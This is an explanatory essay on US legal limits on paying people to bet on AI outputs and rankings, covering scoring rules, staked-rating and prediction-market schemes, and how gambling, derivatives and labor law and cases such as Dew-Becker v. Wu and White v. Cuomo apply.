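# Legal and regulatory limits on paying people to bet on AI outputs

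## What does it mean to pay people to bet on AI outputs?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. The companies that build them depend on people to check the replies. These people commonly earn a fixed sum per hour or per task, but some schemes instead tie pay to whether a judgment or prediction is right. A participant might bet money that a model's answer is correct, or that one company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of the month.

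In the United States, a payment of this kind can count as gambling under state law, as a derivative (a contract whose value depends on an outside price or event) under federal law, as pay for work under labor law, or as more than one of these at once. Much depends on who puts up the money, whether the participant can lose any, what the bet is about and who may take part.

People can bet on an AI output or an AI result. An AI output is a single answer, judgment or action that an AI model produces, such as one reply to a medical question. An AI result is a public fact about AI models, such as a benchmark score, a place in a ranking or a release date. A bet on an output mostly interests the sponsor who wants the answer checked and the rater, who earns money by judging or predicting the quality of outputs. Somebody has to declare the answer right or wrong before the bet can settle. A bet on a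 result settles against a public source, and people with no link to an AI company may want to take either side. The Information reported that bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million.

Most bets on the "best" model rely on Arena, which ranks models using the votes of users who compare pairs of answers. The result of such a bet therefore depends on many small judgments of individual outputs.

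### Why a sponsor would want bets

Flat pay gives a rater no reason to try hard. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes the present system as resting on an honor code or on cumbersome checks by experts. Pay per task may be worse, since it rewards speed, as Stone (2026), in *Proof of Quality*, argues. (Stone runs Sapien, a company that sells an alternative.)

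A bare verdict also leaves out how confident the rater is. "Correct" from a rater who is 55% sure looks the same as "correct" from one who is 99% sure, yet the sponsor would want to treat the two differently. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) shows how a usable measure of confidence can help. The Google DeepMind team's AI fact-checker, working alone, classified 87.7% of 1,918 AI-written sentences correctly. When the team sent human raters only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. A sponsor who wants equally useful confidence numbers from people has to give them a stake in those numbers. A bet does this because a rater who says 99% and is wrong does much worse than one who says 60% and is wrong.

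Money may not improve judgment as reliably as the theory suggests. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy over at least six ratings. On the low-confidence sentences, raters without AI help scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, the bonus seemed to help (67.1% against 61.4%), but the difference was only just statistically significant.

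Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told half of their 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy. This is a weak test of betting because the bonus depended on whether an AI model that imitated the participant's way of questioning would improve by ten percentage points, and nobody earned it. Neither team paid for a stated probability, so the case for doing so rests more on arithmetic than on trials with raters.

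One small trial, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), used AI models in place of the raters. The models received a million fictional coins and staked some of them on whether another model would answer a question correctly. Their predictions were right 81.5% of the time with the coins and 79.1% without.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a payment. Suppose a sponsor asks how likely it is that an AI answer is correct and pays by this rule:

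payment = $10 × (1 − (outcome − p)²)

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A rater who says 80% gets $10 × (1 − 0.04) = $9.60 if the answer is correct, and $10 × (1 − 0.64) = $3.60 if it is not.

Now suppose the rater really does believe 80%, and consider what different reports would earn on average.

| Report | Pay if correct | Pay if incorrect | Average pay | Average after subtracting $8 |
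|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | −$0.50 |
| 60% | $8.40 | $6.40 | $8.00 | $0.00 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 | +$0.40 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 | $0.00 |

Raters earn the most on average by reporting the probability they believe, whatever it is. If a rater believes the probability is q and reports p, the average payment is $10 × (1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²). The report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q and reduces the payment more the further p is from q.

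The squared error inside the formula is the Brier score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses it to grade AI models, calls it a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Squaring the error is essential to this property. If the sponsor instead paid $10 × (1 − |outcome − p|), a rater who believed 80% would average $6.80 by reporting 80% and $8.00 by reporting 100%, so careful raters would learn to exaggerate.

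Next the sponsor subtracts $8 from every payment. The rater who says 80% now gains $1.60 if the answer is correct and loses $4.40 if it is not. The deduction is the same whatever the rater reports, so it doesn't change which report is best, and a rater who takes part should still say 80%. But the rater can now lose money. Charging $8 to enter and then paying by the original formula has the same effect. The $8 is then a stake, which is money or something else of value that a participant can lose if the prediction is wrong.

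The deduction does affect who takes part. A rater whose belief is between about 28% and 72% now expects to lose money even when reporting honestly, and will skip the question if the scheme allows it. The sponsor would then get the fewest reports on the answers that are hardest to judge.

All this assumes a risk-neutral rater, who cares only about the average payoff. A cautious rater who believes 80% may report 70% to narrow the gap between the payoffs for a correct and an incorrect answer. Experimenters avoid this problem with a "binarized" rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. A report of 80% would give a 96% chance of $10 if the answer is correct and a 36% chance if it is not. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of $10 to a lower one then does best by reporting their true belief.

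Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, used a rule of this type with 377 US residents. Participants estimated whether the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI recommendation, and then estimated again. One of each participant's estimates, drawn at random, set their chance of the bonus. The theory also assumes that participants understand the rule or trust what the experimenter says about it, but explaining such a rule in detail can make reports less truthful.

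### Five model schemes

Real designs vary a great deal, but most of the legal questions come up in the following five.

| Scheme | What participants do | Where winnings come from | Can participants lose money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Staked rating | Raters put their own money on whether reviewers will judge an AI answer correct | The sponsor, the losers' stakes, or both | Yes |
| B. Scored rating | Raters state probabilities and a scoring rule sets their pay | The sponsor | No |
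| C. Public market | Members of the public trade for cash on which model will top a ranking | Other traders | Yes |
| D. Staff market | Employees trade inside their company | The company, if winnings are worth anything | Not with play money |
| E. Tournament | Entrants forecast for free and the best win cash | The sponsor's prize fund | No |

**Scheme A.** Sapien's system is a commercial example. A contributor locks some of the company's crypto tokens as a stake, does a task such as evaluating a model's output, and waits for reviewers to accept or reject the work. Stone gives the rule as "Get it right, earn. Get it wrong, get slashed", where slashing means confiscating a stake. Sapien's technical documentation, *Proof of Quality*, describes milder penalties. An occasional poor task brings a warning, retraining or a temporary restriction. Contributors can lose up to 25% of their stake for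 repeated problems and all of it for fraud. Bigger and longer stakes also raise the reward, up to 1.5 times for 2,500 tokens locked for a year. In February 2026 the system was running on a test network, and Stone planned a full launch in the second quarter.

Sapien's reviewers have no answer key, so a contributor bets on what other people will say about the output, which is not quite the same as betting on whether it is right. Researchers call the general method peer prediction. The sponsor scores each rater by how the rater's reports correlate with those of others. This method guarantees less than the quadratic rule does about whether honesty is the best strategy. Telling the truth earns the best score when the others tell the truth too, and the usual proofs assume raters who care only about their average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) found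 that no earlier mechanism extends the guarantee to raters with other goals without strong assumptions, and it introduced one that does so for yes-or-no judgments.

*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a more adversarial version for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Anyone may challenge an agent's result by staking money against it. Verifiers then check the work, and whichever side is wrong loses its stake. Reppo, a blockchain network for AI training data, has annotators lock tokens to get voting power and calls this a prediction market.

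In **Scheme B**, the sponsor supplies all the money. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants looked at images of cells and typed the probability that each was a "blast", an immature blood cell. For part of the experiment, they saw an AI model's prediction after each judgment. In the final phase, a participant's average Brier score determined their chance of winning $4. Participants who did badly could miss out on the $4 but could not lose any of their own money.

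The participants bet on the cell, not on the AI, just as Kovach and colleagues' participants bet on the photograph. If a sponsor instead asked "How likely is it that the AI's answer is correct?" and changed nothing else, the result would be exactly scheme B. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) is closer to scheme B in what its subjects bet on, but further from it in the payment formula. Its subjects earned a bonus if their guesses were close enough to what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose in a set of economic decisions.

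Small changes in the payment table can move a scheme from B towards A. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave judges bonuses that depended on their confidence. A judge with enough confident mistakes could in principle have finished with a negative bonus, though none did. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) scored judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer and ranked them on a leaderboard, but paid them by the hour regardless of their scores, so they weren't betting money on their answers.

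**Scheme C.** An event contract pays a set sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms describe one that pays $1 if a named model holds the top rank on Arena at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a chosen date. Someone who buys at 60 cents gains 40 cents if right and loses 60 if wrong, before any fees, so buying makes sense only to someone who thinks the chance is above 60%. Someone who thinks the chance is lower has a reason to take the other side, and the two traders together put up the $1. A prediction market is a venue where people trade such contracts, and observers read its prices as probabilities.

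Prices only approximate probabilities. For the top model on July 6, 2026, Robinhood's *Best AI this week* page listed Claude at 98 cents, ChatGPT at 2 cents, and Amazon Nova, Dola and Gemini at 1 cent each. These prices add up to $1.03, although only one of them could pay out. Under the *TOPMODEL* terms, prices move in whole cents, so the lowest price implies a 1% chance even for a model with almost no chance of winning.

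A contract's settlement rules can matter as much as the forecast. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, both offer contracts on the best AI model on December 31, 2026, and both use Arena's text ranking. According to DeFi Rate, Kalshi checks a named model at 10 a.m., Polymarket checks the company at noon, and they break ties differently. Polymarket's final tiebreaker is alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI, according to the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. Because of these differences, a trader who takes opposite sides on the two markets to hedge could lose both bets.

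People bet on model release dates as well as rankings. Four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 in December 2025 on bets that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information reported suspicions that some traders making such bets had inside knowledge.

**Scheme D.** Google and Anthropic have both built internal prediction markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, which credits The Information. The company gets a forecast from the people who know most about the work and might not volunteer bad news in a meeting. Employees lose nothing if they bet wrong, but the scheme would involve real money if the company sold the play money for cash or converted winnings into bonuses.

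**Scheme E.** Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments that are free to enter. Metaculus (2025) describes them in its rules as skills-based, and an algorithm usually divides the prize money according to forecast accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* had a $10,000 prize pool and included AI among its topics; only the forecasts standing on January 17 counted towards the prizes. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* offered $58,000 to people who built forecasting bots and did not allow humans to step in once a bot was running.

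Metaculus' payouts depend partly on rank, which weakens the scoring rule's incentive to forecast honestly. An entrant who cares only about finishing first may do better with bold forecasts than with honest ones. The entrant loses no money either way, but how far that settles the legal question depends on which law applies.

### Three bodies of law, and who enforces them

No single agency regulates schemes like these. The three bodies of law apply different tests, so a scheme can comply with one and violate another. Scheme A is the most legally exposed because the rater risks money, the payout depends on an uncertain event, and the sponsor gets useful work from the rater.

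State gambling law deals with people who risk something of value for a prize they may not win. Each state writes its own definition of gambling, so a scheme open to the whole country must account for all of them. State attorneys general, gaming regulators and local prosecutors enforce these laws. Depending on the state, they can order an operator to stop, sue it, or bring criminal charges.

Federal derivatives law comes mainly from the Commodity Exchange Act. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) licenses the exchanges, receives their new contracts and brings civil cases, while the Department of Justice prosecutes crimes. Contracts on AI results have gone through this system since at least November 2024, when Kalshi (2024) sent the CFTC the terms of a contract on the gap between the Arena scores of OpenAI's and Google's best models.

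Individual traders can also face charges. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that on May 27, 2026, authorities charged a Google software engineer with civil violations of the Act and with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over prediction-market bets that allegedly used confidential company data.

Labor law regulates the work rather than the wager. The federal Fair Labor Standards Act sets a minimum wage and overtime pay for employees, and many states set higher ones. The first dispute is therefore often over whether a rater is an employee or an independent contractor. The Wage and Hour Division of the US Department of Labor enforces the federal act, and state labor agencies enforce their own rules, but workers can also sue for unpaid wages without waiting for either agency.

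## When is a bet on an AI output illegal gambling?

No US court has ruled on whether staking money on an AI model's answer is gambling. A judge would probably start from the definition most states share, under which a person gambles by paying something of value, which lawyers call consideration, to try to win a prize on an outcome governed by chance. If any of these three elements is missing, the activity usually isn't gambling, although some states have statutes that cover it anyway.

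No federal statute defines gambling for the whole country. Kinnaird (2023), in *Reconsidering the Legal Definition of Gambling*, traces the three elements to *FCC v. American Broadcasting Co.*, a 1954 case about radio and television giveaways in which the Supreme Court was defining a lottery. Kinnaird argues that judges have since applied the definition to activities it fits badly, especially those that mix luck with judgment. Scheme A, in which raters bet their own money on whether reviewers will judge an AI answer correct, also mixes the two.

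Scheme A clearly involves both consideration and a prize. Most states count only a payment with economic value as consideration, which is a stricter test than contract law uses. In *American Broadcasting*, the Court held that it was not enough for contestants at home to listen to the program. A rater who puts down $8 risks something of obvious value. Returning the $8 after a correct judgment doesn't change this, because the rater could have lost it.

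Crypto tokens probably count too if the holder can sell them. Virtual items are harder to classify. Kinnaird cites the UK Gambling Commission, which declined to treat "loot boxes" (paid mystery prizes in video games) as gambling where players could use the prizes only inside the game. On similar reasoning, a token with no buyers and no use outside the rating scheme might not count. Sponsors can also try to remove the consideration by offering free entry or using play money, but the disputed element in scheme A as it stands is chance.

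### How much chance is too much?

Most states use the predominant-factor test, under which an activity is gambling if chance outweighs skill in deciding the result. The threshold is 50% in theory, but Kinnaird reports that judges seldom estimate percentages and instead look for what really controls the outcome.

A contest can count as a game of skill even when nearly everyone fails. Kinnaird gives the example of hole-in-one competitions, which several courts have classed as games of skill. The odds against a hole-in-one are about 48,000 to 1 for an average golfer and about 14,000 to 1 for an elite professional, so skill more than triples the chance of winning.

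Under the material-element test, which New York wrote into its criminal law in 1965, a game is a game of chance if chance matters to the result, even if skill matters more. In *People v. Turner* (1995), a New York court applied this test to the shell game, in which an operator hides a ball under one of three shells, moves them around and takes bets on where the ball is. A sharp-eyed spectator might follow the ball, but the court still called it a game of chance, partly because a spectator could always ignore the movements and pick at random.

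A few states, including Texas and Hawaii, use the any-chance test. A Texas appeals court applied it to coin-pusher machines in 1993 and reasoned that the proportion of skill to chance made no difference, even at 99 to 1. Taken literally, the test would make chess gambling, because a random draw decides who plays white and moves first. Kinnaird suspects that judges in these states would require chance to have some meaningful effect, which would make the any-chance test hard to distinguish from the material-element test. A sponsor therefore can't predict a result just by looking up which test a state uses.

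### Statutes that need no finding of chance

Under some laws, a bet can be gambling regardless of how much skill it involves. The New York State Senate's *Gambling offenses; definitions of terms*, the text of Penal Law section 225.00, defines gambling as staking something of value on either a "contest of chance", which it defines by the material-element test, or "a future contingent event not under his control or influence". There must also be an agreement that the person will receive something of value if a certain outcome occurs.

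Skill is no defense to the second kind of gambling. A boxing expert who correctly predicts nine fights out of ten still has no control over the fights. The same is true of a rater who is excellent at spotting an AI model's mistakes but can't influence the model's output or the reviewers' decisions.

New York also has a broader civil rule, the New York State Senate's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014), which makes wagers on any "unknown or contingent event" unlawful. The word "unknown" could matter for AI outputs, because a model's answer may already be written, and already be right or wrong, before anyone bets on it.

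### What the fantasy-sports cases decided

The closest cases concern fantasy sports. Players choose real athletes for an imaginary team and score points based on how those athletes perform in real games. Like a rater, a fantasy player uses knowledge to predict what other people will do. In all three leading cases, the courts rejected the claim that the contests were gambling, but for different reasons.

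In the first, *Humphrey v. Viacom* (2007), the plaintiff sued ESPN and other operators over entry fees, under state laws that let an outsider recover other people's gambling losses. A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the case. Samson's *Charles E. Humphrey, Jr. v. Viacom, Inc., et al* quotes the court's three reasons for holding that the fees were not bets: participants paid them unconditionally, the operators guaranteed prizes of a fixed amount, and the operators did not compete for those prizes. Participants also received a season of statistics and league administration for their money. The plaintiff hadn't claimed that the leagues were illegal lotteries, so the court did not decide that question and did not have to weigh skill against chance.

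Sports Litigation Alert's *New Jersey Federal Court Scuttles Anti-Gambling Suit Against Fantasy Sports Operators* reports that the court also worried that if an entry fee were a bet, people who run ordinary contests could face criminal charges.

The Illinois Supreme Court weighed skill against chance in *Dew-Becker v. Wu* (2020). Colin Dew-Becker and Andrew Wu each paid $109 to enter a one-day basketball contest on the website FanDuel. Wu won and collected $200, and FanDuel kept $18. Dew-Becker sued Wu to get $100 back under a law that let gamblers recover losses of $50 or more from the winner.

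Illinois defined gambling to include games of skill as well as chance, but exempted contestants in a "bona fide contest for the determination of skill". The majority adopted the predominant-factor test to decide what qualified. It rejected the any-chance test because every contest involves some chance, and the material-element test because "material" is too subjective. Citing peer-reviewed studies showing that skill is the main factor in head-to-head fantasy basketball, it held that Dew-Becker had not been gambling and so could not recover his money.

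Justice Karmeier, the only dissenter, objected that neither side had put those studies before the court. He also thought the majority should have looked instead at what controls the final result, and he cited courts in about a dozen other states that do. A runner can train for bad weather or speed up to recover lost time, but someone who bets on the race can do nothing once it starts. Karmeier thought a fantasy player is like the bettor, and that knowledge only improves the player's guess. He warned that the majority's method would legalize poker as soon as a study found that skill predominates in it.

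New York's constitution has prohibited most kinds of gambling since 1894, but in 2016 the legislature declared that fantasy contests meeting certain conditions were not gambling, and authorized them. Two lower courts applied the Penal Law's definition of gambling and found that the contests met it, because participants cannot control how athletes perform. In 2022, the New York Court of Appeals reversed them by four votes to three in *White v. Cuomo*.

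The majority held that "gambling" in the constitution has its 1894 meaning, and that the test then was whether chance dominated. Evidence before the legislature indicated that teams chosen by skilled players beat randomly generated ones more than 80% of the time. The majority also held that the contests were not bets on future events, because participants paid a set fee, a neutral operator awarded prizes fixed in advance, and participants competed against each other in a game separate from the real matches.

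Judge Wilson wrote in dissent that betting on how many touchdowns one player will score is plainly gambling, and that combining several such bets into a points total is still gambling.

*New York Court Changes Definition of Gambling* (Rose 2022) concludes that New York has joined the states that define gambling as a game determined more by chance than by skill. That may be too broad for prosecutions, because the court's majority was interpreting the constitution and expressly declined to decide whether the Penal Law's "material degree" test is stricter. The majority also noted that the level of skill would not settle whether a game that incorporates bets is gambling. It gave weight to the legislature's judgment about fantasy sports, and a sponsor of bets on AI outputs has no equivalent statute to rely on.

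### Would staked rating pass?

The entry-fee argument that succeeded in *Humphrey* fails for scheme A at each step. Raters get their stake back only if they are right, so the payment is conditional. The sponsor does not guarantee that anyone will win a fixed prize. The sponsor also either keeps the losers' stakes, which gives it a direct interest in raters being wrong, or passes them to the winners, which looks like the common pool that the New York judges associated with betting.

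A sponsor could fix most of this by charging every rater a flat, non-refundable fee to enter a month-long contest and promising $1,000 to whoever judges the most answers correctly. That would look much more like fantasy sports, but it would weaken the link between each stated judgment and the rater's money, which was the reason for having stakes.

**Is judging an AI answer a skill?** A pharmacist will probably catch more errors in a model's advice on drug interactions than a member of the public would. It is harder to decide how many judgments a court should look at. Suppose a rater is right 60% of the time on questions where a coin toss would be right half the time. The rater has a 40% chance of losing on any single question, but about a 98% chance of being right more often than wrong over 101 of them. The Illinois majority relied on studies of fantasy sports results in general, which would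 help this rater. Karmeier replied that success over many rounds shows, at most, that skill plays a part in the scheme as a whole. In scheme A every answer carries its own stake, so a judge could easily treat each one as a separate bet.

The sponsor would also need evidence that some raters are reliably better than others. The Google DeepMind team reported average accuracy, which doesn't show this. Records showing that the same people keep coming out ahead would be better evidence.

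A language model usually writes by picking each word at random from a set of likely candidates, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Whether this randomness legally makes a bet on the answer a bet on chance probably depends on when the rater bets.

Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly in 70% of its attempts. If raters must bet before the model answers, even an expert can do no better than bet on "correct" every time and win 70% of the bets. If raters read the answer before betting, chance no longer affects the outcome, and an expert could in principle be right every time. A sponsor who wants to argue that winning depends on skill should therefore show raters the answer before taking their bets.

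This may not be enough on its own, because in the shell game, too, the ball was already in place when the spectators bet. Karmeier quoted a 1924 Supreme Court opinion: "What a man does not know and cannot find out is chance to him". A rater with an hour and access to medical journals can find out whether a medical answer is right, but one with thirty seconds and no search tool is closer to the spectator at the shell game.

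The judges in *White* discussed an older New York case, *People ex rel. Ellison v. Lavin* (1904), that suggests the same distinction. Customers had competed to guess how many cigars the government would tax in a given month. The *Lavin* court found that chance dominated because the organizers had designed the contest to eliminate knowledge and judgment as far as they could. A rating scheme that gives people time and good sources increases the role of knowledge and judgment.

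**What changes when a panel decides?** Scheme A settles bets by the verdict of human reviewers, which adds a source of luck that an answer key would not. Suppose each reviewer reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. A rater who is always right about the AI's answers would still lose 20% of bets if a single reviewer decides. With a majority vote, the rater would lose about 10% with three reviewers and 6% with five. Published criteria and a right of appeal should reduce the luck further.

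A bigger panel does not take the bet outside New York's second kind of gambling, however, because the panel's verdict is still a future event that the rater does not control. An existing answer key is better for the sponsor, who can argue that the AI's answer was already right or wrong before the bet, so the bet does not depend on a future event. This argument is much weaker against the civil rule, which covers unknown events as well as contingent ones.

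The sponsor may do better to argue that the reviewers are judging the rater's own work. The *White* majority contrasted bets with spelling bees, golf tournaments and essay competitions, in which people win or lose by their own performance. Sapien's contributors are arguably like these contestants, because reviewers accept or reject the work they submit. A stake lost for careless work also resembles a deposit that a contractor forfeits for a bad job. The argument is stronger for a rater who writes a reasoned assessment than for one who clicks "correct" and waits to see whether the panel agrees.

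The table compares the easiest and hardest versions of scheme A to defend. The entries are predictions, since no court has tested either version.

| Rule | Raters study a finished answer; an answer key decides | Raters bet before the model answers; a panel decides |
|---|---|---|
| Predominant factor | Good argument for skill | Weak argument for skill |
| Material element | Uncertain | Probably gambling |
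| Any chance | Probably gambling | Almost certainly gambling |
| Future contingent event | Arguable | Probably gambling |

A sponsor who recruits raters online from every state has to satisfy the strictest of these rules or exclude residents of the states that apply them.

### Federal crimes for operators

The Congressional Research Service (2006) counted at least seven federal criminal statutes that illegal internet gambling can violate, including those on racketeering and money laundering. Three matter most for bets on AI outputs, and Congress aimed all three at people who run gambling businesses.

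The Illegal Gambling Business Act turns some violations of state law into federal crimes. The Ninth Circuit's *Illegal Gambling Business*, a model jury instruction, lists what prosecutors must prove. The business must be illegal gambling under state law, and at least five people must conduct, finance, manage, supervise, direct or own it. It must also either run for more than thirty days or take in $2,000 on a single day. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition of illegal gambling businesses* (2011) sets a maximum prison term of five years.

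Most staked-rating companies would meet the Act's size requirements almost at once. A company with few staff might still reach five people if prosecutors counted its paid reviewers, since no bet can settle without them. A company's federal risk under the Act therefore depends almost entirely on whether it violates state gambling law, and losing the argument about chance in one state could be enough to make it liable.

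The Wire Act of 1961, codified in the U.S. Code as *Transmission of wagering information; penalties*, is probably less of a threat. It applies to people "engaged in the business of betting or wagering" who use interstate wires, including the internet, to send bets or related information. The penalty is up to two years in prison. Part of the text refers to bets on "any sporting event or contest", and government lawyers have disagreed about whether that phrase limits the whole Act.

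In 2011 the Justice Department concluded that the Wire Act covers only sports betting. In 2018 it took the opposite view. New Hampshire's lottery sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire sided with the narrower reading in *New Hampshire Lottery Commission v. Barr* (2019). A federal appeals court agreed in 2021, but its decision binds only the federal courts in Puerto Rico and most of New England.

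On the narrower reading, a bet on whether a chatbot answered a medical question correctly falls outside the Act. It is a little less certain that a bet on which model will lead a ranking does too, because a prosecutor could call the ranking a "contest" and argue that the Act also covers non-sporting contests.

The third statute, the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, makes it a crime for a gambling business to accept payment for illegal internet gambling. PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5362* summarizes the definition of illegal internet gambling as placing or sending an online bet that breaks federal or state law where the bet is made or received. Like the Illegal Gambling Business Act, this statute mostly depends on whether another law forbids the bet.

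Its definition of a bet is narrower than New York's. Under the U.S. Code, a person bets only by staking something of value on a contest of others, a sporting event or a game subject to chance, or by buying an opportunity to win a prize that depends mostly on chance. An AI model's answer to one question is neither a sporting event nor, in any ordinary sense, a contest. Prosecutors would therefore probably have to show that scheme A is a game subject to chance, and the arguments about sampling and panels would apply again.

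Congress also excluded several kinds of transaction from the 2006 statute, including trades on an exchange registered under the Commodity Exchange Act and transactions exempt from that Act. A public market in AI rankings that holds the right federal license can therefore take customers' payments without violating the statute. But under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling*, the statute doesn't change any other federal or state gambling law, so whether a state can still prosecute the exchange depends on a separate dispute about federal power.

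The exclusion for fantasy sports also covers an "educational game or contest", so it might cover a contest in judging AI answers, but the conditions are strict. The organizer must announce the prizes in advance, and their value can't depend on the number of entrants or the fees they pay. Winning must reflect the participants' relative knowledge and skill, and must depend mainly on accumulated statistics on individuals' performance in multiple real-world events.

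Scheme A fails the first condition if losers' stakes pay the winners, and a bet on one answer involves no accumulated statistics. A month-long contest with fixed prizes comes closer to qualifying, but its statistics would describe an AI model's performance, and a court might not accept a model as an "individual". A further exclusion covers games in which participants stake nothing of value, but it doesn't cover scheme A because raters stake something of value.

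### What the participant risks

These federal statutes pose much less risk to raters than to sponsors, because someone who only places bets is not in the business of betting, does not run or own a gambling business, and does not accept payments for one.

New York makes a similar distinction. Its Penal Law has a separate category for a "player", and the Court of Appeals describes promoting gambling as an offense committed by someone other than a player. The operator can face a felony charge at a fairly low volume of bets. According to FindLaw's *Promoting gambling in the first degree*, a bookmaker commits the felony by accepting more than five bets totaling over $5,000 in one day. If a court treated staked rating as bookmaking, 600 raters staking $10 each in one day would meet that threshold.

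The operator can be liable even when the players are not gambling. In *People v. Jun Feng* (2012), a New York City court heard a case about a mahjong room where the house took $1 whenever a player won $15 or more in a hand. According to the law-firm summary in *NY Penal Law § 225.05*, the court did not consider playing mahjong to be gambling, but found that the house had promoted gambling by taking its cut. A sponsor who keeps a share of raters' stakes is in a similar position.

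Participants are more exposed in Illinois, where the law at issue in *Dew-Becker* applied to anyone who knowingly played a game for money, except in genuine contests of skill. Losers could also sue winners to recover their money. The lower courts in that case had ruled that a loser could not recover when a website had arranged the game. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this reasoning before deciding the case on skill, so a sponsor can't count on its role as intermediary to prevent such suits.

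If staked rating counted as gambling there, a rater who lost $50 or more could sue whoever won the money. That would be the other raters if they receive the losers' stakes, but if the sponsor keeps the money, the obvious defendant would be the sponsor. It could not easily use the defense that worked for ESPN, that it had no stake in who won.

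## Does it help if participants cannot lose their own money?

It usually helps. If participants pay nothing of value, there is no consideration, so the scheme falls outside most states' definition of gambling, no matter how much luck affects who wins. Free participation also avoids most problems under laws that treat betting as gambling regardless of skill, since even New York's rule on future events applies only to someone who stakes or risks something of value. However, a sponsor who charges no entry fee may still take something else from participants that a court would count as consideration.

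### Payments other than cash

A required purchase is the clearest example. Florida's law on prize promotions, *Game promotion in connection with sale of consumer products or services* (Florida Senate, 2023), bars operators from requiring "an entry fee, payment, or proof of purchase". An AI company that let only its paying subscribers enter a prize draw would probably break this rule even if it charged no separate entry fee, because the subscription price would include the price of entry.

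California law defines this kind of hidden payment, but the definition applies only to simulated gambling. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 831* (2025) defines "indirect consideration" to include a token that a player gets free with a related purchase and can exchange for a prize or a chance to win one.

Whether effort counts as consideration is less certain. Bell (2009), in *Private Prediction Markets and the Law*, warns companies that employees who volunteer for an internal market could be said to stake their own time and effort, and that this would be enough for consideration. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that contestants in broadcast giveaways who only listened at home had not given consideration. Checking AI answers differs from listening to the radio because companies pay people to do it, so a rater who works for an hour for only a chance at a bonus has given up something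 with a market price. The sponsor can weaken this argument by paying a fixed sum for the hour and adding the bonus to it.

Personal data probably doesn't count as consideration on its own. An email address may be valuable to the sponsor, but the audience's attention was also valuable to the broadcasters in the 1954 case, and an entrant gives up almost nothing by providing an address. A sponsor that sells the data, or asks for much more of it than the contest needs, would have a weaker case.

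### Free entry and registered prizes

Some promoters take paid entries but also let people enter free, so that nobody has to pay for the chance to win. New Jersey's 2025 statute, reproduced in the New Jersey State Library's *Legislative History Checklist* (2025), requires free and paid entries to have identical odds, and the sponsor must disclose those odds unless it allows unlimited entries. A paid entry must come with food, soft drinks or other merchandise worth no more than $20. Tokens don't qualify as merchandise if their only use is to enter the sweepstakes or if the sponsor will exchange them for money.

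These conditions suit a random draw better than a forecasting contest, where the odds depend on who is forecasting. A sponsor of a paid forecasting contest might do better under an older New Jersey law, *Participation in contests of skill not deemed unlawful gambling*, which allows entry fees for contests of skill. The older law probably still protects such contests, because the 2025 statute makes an exception for sweepstakes that other state laws authorize.

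Even a free promotion may have to register. The New York State Senate's *Use of games of chance in selling commodities* (2014) and the Florida statute both set a financial threshold of $5,000, but their deadlines differ. FindLaw's copy of the Florida law still had that threshold in August 2026.

| Requirement | New York | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Total prizes that trigger registration | Over $5,000 | Over $5,000 |
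| Filing deadline before the start | 30 days | 7 days |
| Filing fee | $100 | $100 |
| Security for the prizes | Trust account or bond for the full value | Trust account or bond for the full value |
| Deadline for listing winners of more than $25 | 90 days after the end | 60 days after the winners are final |

Suppose a chatbot company asks the public to guess its next benchmark score and draws the winner of a $10,000 prize from the correct entries. The company would need to register in both states, because chance picks the winner and the contest advertises a consumer product.

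The organizer of Scheme E, a free forecasting tournament with cash prizes, has a better argument that these rules don't apply. The Metaculus prize pools described earlier exceed the threshold, but New York's rule covers only prizes "determined by chance" and Florida's applies only where chance is present. Florida also exempts nonprofits and organizations that don't sell consumer products or services. If charged with gambling, the organizer could argue that entrants pay nothing and that forecasting takes skill. If a court treated entrants' effort as payment, the organizer could still rely on skill, as the organizer of an essay competition would.

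### Whose money is an endowment?

Scored rating (scheme B) involves no stake in the ordinary sense, because raters can't lose money of their own. (Derivatives law may treat the same payment differently, because a payment can depend on an event even if the recipient risked nothing.)

A sponsor can lose this protection by charging for compulsory training, holding a refundable deposit, or deducting $4 from last week's confirmed earnings after a bad forecast. In each case, raters are risking their own money, and the scheme becomes a version of A.

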